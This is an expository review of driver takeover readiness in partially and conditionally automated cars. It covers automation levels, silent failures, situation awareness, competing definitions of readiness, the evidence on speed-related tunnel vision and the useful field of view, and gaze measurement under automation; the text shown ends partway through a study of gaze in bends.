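# Driver takeover readiness in partially automated vehicles: visual field, attention and situation awareness

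## Levels of driving automation, takeover and what readiness means

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed for long stretches, but most still need a person behind the wheel who can drive when the automation cannot handle a situation. The driver's return to manual control is called a takeover. Takeover readiness is how likely the driver is to take over successfully if needed now, given the driver's state and the situation. Carmakers and safety bodies want to estimate it from moment to moment, mostly with driver monitoring systems. These systems use in-car sensors, usually a camera aimed at the face, to infer whether the driver is attentive and trigger alerts.

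Any estimate of a driver's readiness to take over depends on assumptions about how vision and attention work. One assumption is that high speed or mental load narrows what a driver can see, like looking down a tunnel, and that the narrower the view, the less ready the driver is to take over. Testing this idea requires specifying the kind of takeover and what "ready" means.

### Who has to watch the road

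SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the car industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives everywhere, in all conditions). Takeover research mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in unprompted. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving within set limits, for example in slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over when signalled. SAE's plain-language chart (SAE, 2022) states the Level 2 duty as "You must constantly supervise these support features" and the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive".

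Level 2 and Level 3 can feel identical from the driver's seat, since the car steers, accelerates and brakes in both. At Level 3, the car also takes over the job of noticing things on the road and reacting to them. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, calls this a fundamental paradigm change because Level 3 is the first level at which a driver may stop monitoring. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road and intervene when necessary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) avoids the phrase "hands-free" in *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) because drivers might think it means they can use their hands for something else.

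The levels also refer to the role the design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does, as the joint ISO/SAE taxonomy (2021) makes explicit. A Level 2 car is still Level 2, not Level 3, when its driver watches a film, even though nobody is then watching the road.

Level 2 is far more common than Level 3. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that 11.2 million Level 2 cars were sold worldwide in 2020. It found that three makers had brought a Level 3 system to market by August 2025: Honda in Japan, Mercedes-Benz in Germany and two US states, and BMW in Germany. Yet according to Radlmayr, most takeover studies examine the change from Level 3 to fully manual driving, because a driver's performance is easiest to assess when no assistance system interferes with it. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally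 Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) studies limits that the car can foresee and explicitly excludes sudden hazards, such as a braking car or an obstacle entering the lane. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who heard an alarm, although most drivers who may need to take over are in Level 2 cars, which might not give one.

### Requested takeovers and silent failures

A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. The time budget is the time from that signal until the car reaches the hazard or its own limit. The first part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sorts the limits by how much time they leave. A motorway exit is known far in advance. A construction site that the system cannot handle leaves a moderate budget, and ISO treats this type of limit as central to Level 3. Limits set by sensor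 range require an immediate takeover and are typical of Level 2. After the signal, a Level 3 system can keep driving for a while, whereas a Level 2 system may switch off as it sounds the alert.

A silent failure is a situation that the automation cannot handle and gives no warning of. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 car in a construction zone that starts to follow invalid lane markings. Nothing has broken and the software detects no problem, so no alarm sounds. The driver has to notice that the car is off course and override the steering. A Level 3 system, by definition, detects its own limits and issues a takeover request, although a burst tyre or broken steering can still force a takeover without one.

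Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, classifies changes of control by who starts them and whether they are optional. Under this scheme, the takeover in the construction zone is mandatory and driver-initiated, so the driver must act without being told to. Takeover time is normally measured from the takeover request to the driver's first effective steering or braking. Without a request, it has to be measured from when the hazard appears, so it includes the time the driver takes to notice the hazard. Someone who responds to an alarm within two seconds may take much longer to notice that the car is following the wrong lane marking, or may never notice. Takeover times from Level 3 experiments therefore do not apply to silent failures at Level 2.

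### One takeover, step by step

A driver might be reading a magazine in a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when the car beeps and shows a warning about roadworks ahead.

The driver first has to stop reading and put the magazine somewhere. The second part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a guide to designing takeover experiments, lists putting an object down safely and taking off glasses as actions that take time. A driver who keeps the object in one hand may steer less accurately with the other.

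The driver next looks at the road, puts their hands on the wheel and moves their feet to the pedals. A reclined seat or crossed legs delay this. The driver then has to understand the situation behind the alarm, including which lane is closing, how far ahead the closure is, and whether anyone is alongside. They then decide whether to brake, change lane or continue driving manually, before making the first real steering or braking input. ISO counts a further phase in which the driver establishes stable manual control.

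People do not always complete these steps in order. Lu cites research in which drivers took the wheel quickly but still had a poor understanding of the traffic. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a simulator study with 97 participants in which people using a phone often kept using it as they began to drive. This shortened their takeover times, so a fast takeover can mean that the driver skipped a step.

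Understanding the scene doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Lu showed 32 people simulated clips, some of which ended with a car ahead slowing to a standstill in their lane. Except in the one-second clips, they reconstructed the scene about as well with the hazard as without it. But after watching a hazardous scene for nine seconds, they chose a correct manoeuvre only 75% of the time.

Meanwhile the car keeps moving. Dividing a speed in km/h by 3.6 gives metres per second:

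| Speed | Distance in 1 second | In 3 seconds | In 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 42 m | 139 m |
| 100 km/h | 27.8 m | 83 m | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 36.1 m | 108 m | 361 m |

These distances assume constant speed and do not include braking distance. The Department for Transport points out that even in half a second, a car at motorway speed travels about 15 metres.

### Situation awareness and the loop

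The understanding that a driver has to rebuild is called situation awareness. The standard definition, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels. In the first, perception, the driver sees brake lights three cars ahead. In the second, comprehension, the driver understands that traffic is stopping because a lane is closed. In the third, projection, the driver expects the van in the closing lane to cut in.

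Researchers measure situation awareness indirectly, in several ways. In SAGAT, a freeze-and-ask method, they halt a simulation and question the participant about what was in the scene. Lu used a related method, in which 34 people watched traffic clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and then rebuilt each scene by placing cars on a screen. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Rating scales such as SART instead ask people afterwards how well they understood the situation, but drivers cannot lower their rating for a cyclist they never saw. Gaze recordings do not interrupt the driver and work on real roads, where traffic cannot be frozen, but they show only where the driver looked.

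Radlmayr argues that situation awareness is good at explaining a takeover after the fact but cannot predict specific measures of performance. Hua and colleagues describe it both as a measure of takeover performance and as a cause of failed takeovers. Using the concept in both ways can lead to circular reasoning, where a researcher attributes a crash to the driver's lack of awareness and then treats the crash as proof of that lack. Probing the driver's awareness before the outcome is known avoids this circularity.

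A driver is out of the loop when they are not in control of the car or no longer follow what the car and the traffic are doing. The definition has two parts because manual driving involves both a physical loop (steering, feeling the result, correcting) and a mental one (watching, judging, anticipating). Level 3 lets the driver leave both loops, while Level 2 takes over the physical loop and relies on the driver to stay in the mental one with little to do except watch. People are poor at this kind of monitoring. ISO cites evidence that drivers became worse at detecting a rare visual target after as little as 15 minutes of partial automation.

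Resting the hands on the wheel does not fully solve the problem either. ISO reports the view that the learned link between what the eyes see and how far the hands turn fades while the car steers, even if the driver is touching the wheel. The driver then has to recalibrate this link within seconds of taking over.

### Competing definitions of readiness

Some writers treat readiness as a state of the driver. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) follows an ISO report in defining it as the driver's condition during automated driving, which affects the ability to take back control. According to ISO, this condition includes posture, engagement in non-driving tasks, drowsiness, mind wandering, situation awareness and knowing which mode the car is in. ISO adds that the readiness required generally rises as the level of automation falls. A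 Level 2 driver therefore has to be more ready than a Level 3 driver, which is easy to forget when the Level 2 car seems to be driving well.

Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024), in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, cite the same ISO report for a different definition of readiness, the likelihood that the driver will recover control successfully. ISO's wording allows both readings, since it refers to a driver state "that predicts the intervention performance". The likelihood is more demanding to use because it can't be estimated until someone specifies what the driver has to deal with. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore propose judging readiness separately for each scenario. They count a driver as ready if the chance of avoiding a crash in that scenario is at least 99%, a threshold borrowed from a standard on the safety of vehicle electronics.

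Marberger and colleagues proposed a third approach, "driver availability", which compares the time a driver needs with the time available. Radlmayr expresses it as a fraction, time needed divided by time budget, so any value above 1 means the driver is unavailable. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) expresses it as a difference, the budget minus the time needed. Drivers with the same fraction can have different margins. A driver who needs 6 of 8 seconds and a driver who needs 3 of 4 both score 0.75, but the first has two seconds to spare and the second has one. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in that one second. Either version suits Level 3, where the car can estimate roughly when it will reach its limit. Neither is useful in advance of a silent failure, because a car that has not detected the hazard cannot calculate the time left.

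The newest formal definition, from ISO, describes readiness as the driver's "current ability to safely assume parts or all of the dynamic driving task", and divides it into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. ISO uses "availability" to mean being alert, receptive and physically able to act. Marberger and colleagues used the word differently, so the terminology remains unsettled.

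A definition of readiness has to include the hazard. Suppose a driver in a Level 2 car at 100 km/h is looking down at a message and would need four seconds to look up, understand the scene and start to brake. If the car is following bad lane markings towards a barrier 300 metres away, it travels 111 metres before the driver brakes and another 77 metres under firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops with more than 100 metres to spare. If instead the van in front swerves aside and reveals a stationary car 60 metres ahead, the driver's car reaches it in 2.2 seconds, before the driver has started to brake. The driver's posture, gaze and alertness are the same in both cases, so any readiness score based only on those would also be the same.

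In the first two of Radlmayr's simulator studies, the traffic situation strongly affected how well people took over, while the measured changes in driver state did not. These results give some support to treating readiness as a likelihood that depends on both driver and situation, though they do not make the driver's state irrelevant.

### Gaze, visual field, attention and understanding

Discussions of readiness often conflate gaze, visual field, attention and understanding, which can vary separately. Gaze is where the eyes point, and a camera can measure it. The visual field is everything the eyes can detect without moving. It extends far to either side of the point of gaze, so a driver looking at the dashboard may still detect brake lights above it. Attention covers only part of that field at any moment. The useful field of view, the area from which a person can extract task-relevant information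 in one glance, is smaller than the visual field and can change even when eyesight does not. Understanding is how drivers interpret the information they take in.

The tunnel idea concerns the middle of this chain, which is what a driver can detect or attend to away from the point of gaze. Driver monitoring cameras observe the start of the chain, while a successful takeover depends on the end. Gonçalves and colleagues note that a tired or mentally loaded driver may be unready even while looking steadily at the centre of the road. ISO describes a test-track study in which some drivers hit an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They explained that they had trusted the car to avoid it.

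## Experiments on how speed and workload change what drivers see

Experiments find that drivers detect less to the side under some conditions, but they do not yield a fixed field of vision for each speed. Researchers also disagree about whether the loss is mainly at the edges of vision. Road-safety guidance nevertheless often gives specific angles for how the field of vision narrows with speed. A typical chart shows 100° at 40 km/h and only 30° at 130 km/h. If speed did narrow the view by a known amount, a car could estimate part of its driver's readiness from its speed.

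### Where the angles come from

ECMT's *Speed Management* (2006), a report for European transport ministers, gives the 100° and 30° figures. Sécurité routière, the French government's road-safety office, added two speeds between them in its leaflet *La vitesse connaissez-vous ses effets et ses risques ?* (2008). Belgium's federal transport ministry, SPF Mobilité et Transports (2019), gives 30° at 120 km/h instead. In Spain, the newspaper The Leader printed a different set of figures, which the windscreen-repair company Carglass credits to the national traffic authority. Fatal Vision's *Discussion on the Four Ways Speeding Impairs Drivers* (2026), an American training guide, repeats two of the Spanish angles.

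| Publisher | Stated field of vision |
|---|---|
| Sécurité routière | 100° at 40 km/h, 75° at 70, 45° at 100, 30° at 130 |
| SPF Mobilité et Transports | 75° at 70 km/h, 30° at 120 |
| The Leader | 104° at 35 km/h, 70° at 65, 42° at 100, 30° at 130 |
| Fatal Vision | 104° at 56 km/h (35 mph), 70° at 65 (40 mph) |

The last row seems to contain a unit error. Someone apparently changed km/h to mph without converting the number 35, so a driver would lose 34° of vision by speeding up from 35 to 40 mph. Even in the French figures, the rate of loss varies. The field shrinks by 25° between 40 and 70 km/h, by 30° between 70 and 100 km/h, and by 15° between 100 and 130 km/h.

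ECMT credits its picture to the French Ministry of Transport but names no study. Sécurité routière gives no source and says in small print that everything in its leaflet is indicative. Neither publisher states how many people took part, what they had to detect or whether they could move their eyes. Readers therefore can't tell from the published versions whether the angles refer to vision, attention or the spread of glances.

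The blogger Bill Lindeke used an American version of the chart, and a commenter who claimed over 20 years in automotive safety research disputed it. Lindeke reprinted the reply in Streets.mn's *Chart of the Day* (2015). The commenter had looked for a study behind the chart and found none that showed so large a difference between 20 and 30 mph. The best speed comparison the commenter found concerned where drivers glance. At 45 mph and above, glances covered an oval at least twice as large as the chart's circle. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but anyone who trusts the chart could answer it by citing the study.

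The general idea is much older than the French leaflet. *The Eyes and Speed*, an article in New Zealand's *Evening Post* of April 1937, describes road tests reported by the Americans J. R. Hamilton and L. L. Thurstone in a book on safe driving. They said that side vision shrinks "in a fixed ratio" as speed rises, with drivers seeing nearly 15% less at 50 mph than at 45. They also said that at 60 mph the view narrows almost to the road itself. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if each extra 5 mph removed another 15%, a driver at 60 mph would still have 61% of the side vision available at 45.

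Hamilton and Thurstone also reported that drivers focused 1,270 feet ahead at 45 mph and 2,000 feet ahead at 65 mph. Dividing by speed gives 19 and 21 seconds of travel, so drivers at the higher speed looked hardly any further ahead in time. These figures describe only where drivers looked and do not show that they saw less at the sides.

The Texas highway engineer Jac Gubbels made the same inference without any measurements. His *Location and Road-Focus* compared the driver's eyes to an adjustable flashlight, which throws a wide beam nearby and a narrow one far away. The idea persists in practice questions for learner drivers in Spain, such as PracticaTest's *As speed increases*, which refer to the "tunnel vision effect". The City of Santa Barbara's *Speeding Narrows Your View* (2026) warns that drivers going 45 mph or more can concentrate on little besides the road surface directly ahead.

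Even if the angles were right, they would explain little. A 30° field reaches 15° to each side of the line of sight. For a driver looking straight ahead at 130 km/h, a pedestrian standing 5 metres to the side of the car's path would stay inside that field until the car was 19 metres away, half a second before passing, when it would already be too late to brake. But a car approaching on a side road, 30 metres from the junction, would fall outside the field once the driver was within 112 metres of the junction, with about three seconds left before reaching it.

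### What actually changes with speed

Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the tracked line of sight*, put the horizontal field of one eye at about 160° and of both eyes together at about 200°. Disease can remove part of this field, which seriously affects driving. In *The effect of concentric constriction of the visual field*, researchers used pinhole glasses to narrow the field of 88 people with normal sight to 10° or 15°, then tested them on eight simulated hazards, six of which appeared suddenly from the side. Crashes rose in every scenario. Over the eight hazards, drivers averaged 3.7 crashes in the 15° group and 4.6 in the 10° group.

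Speed does not narrow a healthy eye's visual field, because light from the roadside reaches the retina however fast the car is going. German researchers studied the tunnel effect with the federal highway institute. According to RWTH Aachen's *Tunnelblick im Auto* (1996), a short press notice, fast driving left optical sight intact, but drivers took in only what happened in the centre of their view. The team based this on eye movements, which show where drivers looked but cannot establish what they noticed.

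*Street environment, driving speed and field of vision*, a paper for a 1989 conference in Aachen, reports that the effect of speed on drivers' eye movements depended on the type of road. Bartmann, Spijkers and Hess recorded people's eye movements on three types of road, once under instructions to drive slowly and once to drive fast. A chart that gives angles by speed alone could not have predicted these results.

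One simulator experiment tested what drivers detect near the centre of their view and away from it at two French speed limits. People followed a car at 90 km/h in one session and at 130 km/h in another. They reported colour changes in a light near the centre of their view, and signals that appeared at various eccentricities on the rear lights of surrounding vehicles. Performance was worse at the higher speed, and it also declined with the driver's age and with time at the wheel. The posters therefore have some basis, but the experiment found a drop in detection, which can't be converted into a number of degrees of visual field.

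It is also hard to attribute that drop to speed as such, since at least three things change when a car goes faster.

One way speed affects what drivers see is by raising their workload. At 130 km/h a car covers 44% more ground each second than at 90 km/h, so small steering errors grow faster and the driver has to watch the gap to the car in front more closely. That leaves less attention for noticing a signal at the side.

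Speed also changes how fast images move across the driver's view. The image of a post 3 metres to the side of the driver's path, seen 15° away from straight ahead, moves outwards at about 14° per second at 40 km/h and about 46° per second at 130 km/h. Fast motion smears detail, which may be why so many posters blur the edges of their photographs. A blurred roadside is hard to read but still easy to notice. Bickerdt and colleagues point out that people can perceive movement over almost the whole visual field, while they identify colours mostly within 30° of the centre and need the middle for shapes and text.

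Finally, everything at the roadside is in view for less time at higher speeds. At twice the speed, a driver who glances to the side once every two seconds gets half as many chances to spot a particular pedestrian, even if eyesight and attention are unchanged.

The comparison of 90 with 130 km/h changed all three factors together. Separating them would take several experiments: one that varies traffic at constant speed, one that varies speed on an empty road, and one that plays the same road film faster or slower to people who are not steering. Mestre, in *Dynamic Evaluation of the Useful Field of View in Driving*, writes that it is "often claimed" that the useful field shrinks with speed, and it still seems right to treat this as a claim rather than an established finding.

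### The useful field of view and its test

Most of this research is based on the useful field of view, which the psychologist Andries Sanders defined in 1970 in terms of a single fixation, a pause of the eyes between jumps. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of over 175 behavioural studies, gives its diameter as 30°. This figure describes a general working area around the point of gaze and is unrelated to speed, so its match with the posters' figure for 130 km/h is a coincidence.

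Eye clinics measure the visual field by perimetry, in which the patient reports small lights at different positions. *The useful field of view in driving* explains why this was not enough. Many older people with healthy eyes pass perimetry and still struggle with everyday tasks that need peripheral vision. Karlene Ball and colleagues built a computer test to catch such problems. Its three parts, as *The impact of spectacle lenses for myopia control on visual functions* sets them out, get steadily harder:

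1. Processing speed. A car or truck flashes up in the middle of the screen, and the person has to identify which it was.
2. Divided attention. A second object appears towards the edge at the same moment. The person identifies the central one and points out where the other was.
3. Selective attention. The task is the same, but the outer object is hidden among distractors.

Each picture lasts about 17 to 500 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move to the outer object. A screen of visual noise follows to erase any after-image. If the person answers correctly, the next picture is shorter.

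This matters for the tunnel idea because the test score is a time. In *The functional relevance of visuospatial processing speed across the lifespan*, Aul, Brau and colleagues (2023) explain the change from the original concept. Researchers had found that people who could handle targets further out in a given time also needed less time for targets at a given distance, so the test makers fixed the distance and varied the time. Someone with a poor score today needs longer to process a scene, and calling this a "narrow" field of view is a leftover from the older method.

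The test predicts crashes among older drivers. Biswas and Admoni's *Characterizing Drivers' Peripheral Vision via the Functional Field of View* cites a study in which older drivers with an impairment of 40% or more were 2.2 times as likely to crash over the next three years. *Validation of a computerized driving simulator test of cognitive abilities* gives the same ratio and notes that assessors often use the test to judge fitness to drive. If 10 in 100 unimpaired drivers crashed within three years, 22 in 100 impaired drivers would crash and 78 would not. The test helps identify a group at higher risk over years, but it wasn't designed to tell whether a particular driver will notice a hazard in the next few seconds.

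*Transforming a Concept in a Tool* suggests that the test works because it draws on several abilities at once, including the higher-level attention that traffic demands. Its ability to predict therefore does not prove that width of vision is what matters. Aul and colleagues gave a related task of their own online to 4,395 people aged 12 to 62 and found a large effect of age. Sixty-year-olds needed to see the display for 817 milliseconds, compared with 412 for twenty-year-olds. On the standard test, healthy young adults easily reach the shortest possible time in the first two parts, so those parts cannot rank them. Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott (2026) conclude in *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* that no single visual measure is adequate for older drivers, though they list field loss and slow visual processing among the better-supported warning signs.

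Bickerdt and colleagues raise a different objection. Users of the concept often draw a sharp boundary, with full processing inside and none outside. The test also asks people to identify targets at a few positions on a fairly narrow screen while staring at the centre, which no driver does. They propose estimating how likely a driver is to notice a given change at each position instead. They sat 50 people in a car facing screens that covered 147° of their view and showed them a grid of 150 shapes, some of which changed colour, changed form or wiggled. The participants weren't driving, so the study is more about perception in a car seat than in traffic. Still, it treats wiggles and colour changes separately, which isn't possible with a single angle for the boundary.

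### Tunnelling or general interference

Either visual tunnelling or general interference could explain why people miss more targets at the side when workload rises. In visual tunnelling, the loss grows with eccentricity (angular distance from the point of gaze), whereas in general interference it is about equal across the visual field. The invented figures below give the share of targets that a driver detects at eccentricities of 5° and 25°.

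| Condition | Near target (5°) | Far target (25°) | Drop from low load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 90% | 80% | |
| High load, tunnelling | 88% | 50% | 2 points near, 30 far |
| High load, general interference | 70% | 60% | 20 points near, 20 far |

The driver misses more far targets in both high-load rows. An experimenter who shows only far targets will see detection fall and may report a narrowed field, even if detection of near targets would have fallen just as much. *Transforming a Concept in a Tool* uses "shrinkage" to mean a fall in the number of peripheral targets that people detect while doing a central task. That fall is real, but it does not by itself show which pattern occurred.

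Results can look like tunnelling even when an experiment includes near targets. If the near targets are so bright that nobody could miss them, drivers detect close to 100% of them under any load, and only detection of the far targets has room to get worse. Near and far targets should therefore be about equally hard to detect to begin with. Making the far targets larger helps because, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos note, it cancels some of the differences between central and peripheral vision, such as sharpness, though not all of them.

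Eye movements can also make the useful field seem to shrink when it hasn't. Suppose a light sits at the left edge of a simulator screen, 20° from the middle. A relaxed driver looks around and is sometimes gazing only 5° from the light when it comes on. A busy driver looks straight ahead, so the light is always 20° from where they are looking. The busy driver will miss it more often, even if their useful field has not changed.

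Many writers use the same terms for gaze concentration and loss of peripheral detection. *Obstacle Avoidance, Visual Detection Performance, and Eye-Scanning Behavior of Glaucoma Patients* describes an experiment by Engström and colleagues in which an auditory memory task made drivers look more at the centre of the road, and calls this "a phenomenon more commonly known as tunnel vision". Barby's 2014 thesis on driver state, *Detektion und Regulation aktivierungsabhängiger visueller Verengung beim Fahrer*, starts from restricted peripheral perception but cites a definition based partly on how long the driver looks straight ahead. Gaze concentration may accompany a loss of peripheral detection, but it does not measure that loss.

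A gaze-contingent display solves this problem by tracking the eyes and placing each target at a chosen distance from where the driver is looking. Biswas and Admoni describe one such experiment, by Seya and colleagues. Drivers on a simulated expressway had to identify whether a letter E, shown 2.5°, 5° or 7.5° from their gaze, was normal or mirrored. Just before each letter appeared, the screen showed the driver's current gaze position, which may have warned them that a letter was coming. The 19-inch screen could not show letters further than 7.5° from gaze, so the experiment could not have detected tunnelling beyond that.

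Biswas and Admoni covered a wider area with a virtual-reality headset. Ten licensed drivers followed signs through simulated towns with traffic lights, other cars and occasional jaywalkers, and pressed a paddle on the wheel whenever they saw a red ball. Each ball lasted a quarter of a second and could appear anywhere in a region 68° wide and 28° high. Drivers could look wherever they wanted, and the software calculated each ball's angular distance from where they were looking. They were worse at detecting balls in the upper part of their view and immediately after their eyes moved to a new place, but they improved as they kept looking there.

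An earlier experiment by Crundall and colleagues had similar results. Participants watched driving films on a 13.4-inch monitor, rated how dangerous each clip was, and pressed a button when one of four lights at the edges of the screen came on for a fifth of a second. They missed more of the lights that were further from their gaze. When they spotted a light, the fixation during which it came on lasted on average 450 milliseconds longer than when they missed one. That could mean that noticing a light makes people hold their gaze, or that a longer fixation gives them more time to notice lights in their peripheral vision. For the more distant lights, most of the extra time came before the light appeared, which favours the second explanation.

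If that reading is correct, the useful field grows and shrinks several times within a few seconds, at any speed. A chart that gives a single width for 100 km/h would average over those changes. Neither experiment varied workload systematically, so neither can distinguish tunnelling from general interference.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that researchers used to interpret the effect of workload as a narrowing of the useful field of view, but that more recent studies suggest performance drops across the whole retina and the apparent tunnel vision comes from interference between two tasks. If so, the type of task should matter, because interference is stronger when both tasks need the same resource. Reading a message competes with driving for vision, while a phone conversation competes mostly for thought.

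Monotony fits this account less well. In one simulator study, 18 people followed another vehicle for two hours while judging colours in the centre of their view and watching for targets anywhere in the road scene. Detection worsened in the tunnel pattern as the drive went on, although the task did not get harder. *Effect of sleep deprivation and driving duration on the useful visual field* (2003) used a similar car-following task with 9 people in their forties or just over and 10 aged 18 to 30. Each drove for an hour after a normal night and another hour after a night without sleep. Age, driving time and lack of sleep all reduced their ability to process peripheral signals.

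These experiments tested small groups on dull, artificial tasks. Even so, they make it hard to treat tunnelling as a sign of overload, because bored or sleepy drivers can show it too. On present evidence, general interference is the better default assumption for a driver doing two things at once, while tunnelling remains possible for one who has been following the same car for two hours.

### How much drivers get from peripheral vision

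Vision researchers including Benjamin Wolfe and Ruth Rosenholtz have argued that peripheral vision supplies much of the information drivers use. If they are right, a sharp edge to the useful field would matter more than if drivers got little from outside it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos define the periphery as everything beyond the central 5° or so, which makes up more than 95% of the visual field.

In experiments by Summala and colleagues, experienced drivers could keep the car in its lane using peripheral vision alone. Drivers can also recognise signs with a unique outline even when looking far away from them. They can tell from the corner of the eye that a group of people is waiting at the kerb, and which way they are facing, without being able to identify any of them. Peripheral vision also helps guide where drivers look next. Some researchers have therefore put the useful field at 70° instead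 of 30°, which is more than twice the posters' figure for motorway speed.

Peripheral vision is limited by crowding as well as blur. In crowding, objects that sit close together interfere with one another, so people can detect that something is there but cannot pick it out from its neighbours. A motorcycle at a junction is a small object among road markings, signposts and trees, and a driver may look in its general direction and still pull out in front of it. A car at the same distance and the same angle from the centre of gaze is easier to pick out because it is a large block of moving colour.

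Considerable evidence still supports the narrower view that drivers have a limited useful field of view. In experiments, drivers made to rely on peripheral vision kept their lane but reacted slowly when the car in front braked. Many studies have also found that people detect objects more slowly and less reliably the farther those objects are from where they are looking. Some evidence suggests that detection also depends on depth, so a driver attending to a distant lorry may be worse at noticing something close by in nearly the same direction. Defenders of the narrower view can accept that drivers use peripheral vision to keep their lane, while arguing that they often need to identify hazards, which requires looking directly at them.

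Experiments that restricted drivers' view support the idea that different parts of the visual field serve different driving tasks. In one, people with a restricted binocular field positioned the car less accurately on the road and were worse at reversing, but their reaction times and estimates of speed and stopping distance were no worse. Xu and colleagues add that some patients with partial field loss make up for part of it by learning to scan towards the missing side. This literature does not establish precise limits, though. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, most laboratory work on peripheral vision uses simple patterns or letters no more than 20° from the point of gaze, and studies with real-world scenes are rare.

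### What happens when the car does the steering

In nearly all of these experiments, participants either steered or watched a screen with no car to supervise. In manual driving, higher speed both makes the image move faster and gives the driver more work. Partial automation separates these effects. At 130 km/h the roadside still moves past just as fast, but the car keeps its lane and following distance.

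The effect of automation on peripheral detection depends on what caused the loss. If steering and following the vehicle ahead took up attention, detection should improve once the car takes over both tasks. If fast image motion was responsible, detection should not change. If monotony degrades peripheral detection, a long supervised drive could make it worse than driving by hand would. The experiment at 90 and 130 km/h is compatible with all three explanations.

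Biswas and Admoni found that people were worse at detecting targets in the upper part of their view while driving, but not when they did a similar detection task without driving. This is a reason not to assume that findings from manual driving apply to partially automated driving. The comparison is rough, since only six people did the second task and they stared at a cross in an empty virtual room. Supervising a Level 2 car lies somewhere between driving and that task, and it is not clear which it resembles more.

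The glaucoma study comes closer to automation because the simulator controlled the car's speed, so that every participant would face the same demands. People with glaucoma were more likely than the control group to miss letters projected to the side. Earlier simulator studies had found that drivers with poor vision compensate by slowing down, which the automatic speed control prevented. Adaptive cruise control has a similar effect unless the driver intervenes.

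The targets also make these results hard to apply to Level 2 driving. Participants in a detection experiment know that a light or a red ball is coming, and Biswas and Admoni's drivers were shown one about every 12 seconds. A Level 2 driver may go for weeks without a silent failure and has no targets to respond to in the meantime. Someone who catches 90% of expected red balls could do far worse at noticing a single unexpected lane closure, and these experiments don't let us estimate how much worse. They also don't show where drivers look once the car is steering. That requires eye tracking in automated cars.

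## Eye-tracking studies of where drivers look under automation

Drivers look around more when the car does the steering, but not always at the road. In some experiments they looked further ahead, while in others they watched films, used their phones or looked at nothing in particular.

Researchers rely on gaze partly because automation removes their usual evidence of inattention. In manual driving, weaving and late braking can reveal it, but Louw, Madigan and Carsten (2017) point out in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* that these measures are unavailable once the car controls itself.

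### How researchers measure gaze

An eye tracker records the direction of gaze many times a second, as a horizontal and a vertical angle. Researchers then reduce the record to a few numbers:

- Percent road centre is the share of gaze that falls within a set region around the middle of the road ahead. Some researchers count every recorded gaze point, others only fixations.
- Horizontal gaze dispersion is the standard deviation of the horizontal angles, which is roughly how far a typical gaze point lies from the average one. Vertical dispersion is the same for the vertical angles.
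- Glance duration is the time between the eyes arriving at an area, such as a phone, and leaving it. One glance can contain several fixations.
- Glance frequency is how often the eyes move to a given area, usually per second or per minute.

The invented record below gives the horizontal gaze angle of two drivers every half second for five seconds. Zero is the middle of the road, and negative angles are to the left. Driver A checks the lane on each side. Driver B watches a video on a screen 26° to the right.

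| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0° | 0° | −20° | −20° | 0° | 0° | 20° | 20° | 0° | 0° |
| Driver B | 0° | 0° | 0° | 26° | 26° | 26° | 26° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

If the road centre is a circle with a radius of 8°, six of each driver's ten samples fall inside it, so percent road centre is 60% for both. Driver A's average angle is 0°, and four samples lie 20° from it, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 400 = 1,600. Dividing by ten gives 160, and the square root is 12.6°. Driver B's average is 10.4°, and the same steps give 12.7°.

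Drivers A and B score nearly the same on both measures, although A is checking traffic and B is watching a video. Glance duration distinguishes them, because A looks away twice for one second and B looks away once for two seconds. Vertical dispersion might also help if the screen sits low in the dashboard. But only a record of what each driver looked at shows that A was still supervising the car.

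A circle fixed straight ahead of the car also works poorly on bends, where the road curves out of it, so a driver carefully watching the exit of the bend can be scored as looking away from the road centre.

### Gaze and steering in bends

When people steer through a bend, they mostly look at the part of the road they will reach in the next second or two, which at 90 km/h is 25 to 50 metres ahead. Researchers call these looks guiding fixations because they appear to supply the information needed for steering. Drivers also occasionally make look-ahead fixations, in which they look further round the bend and then back.

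Schnebelen, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends*, tested what happens to this pattern when the car steers. Eighteen people drove a simulated rural road without traffic, sometimes steering themselves and sometimes letting the car steer. Cruise control held the speed in both cases, so only the steering differed. The researchers defined the guiding direction as the median gaze direction at each point on the road. They counted gaze as looking ahead if it was more than about 6° (before the bend) or 7° (in the bend) from the guiding direction, towards the bend's exit.

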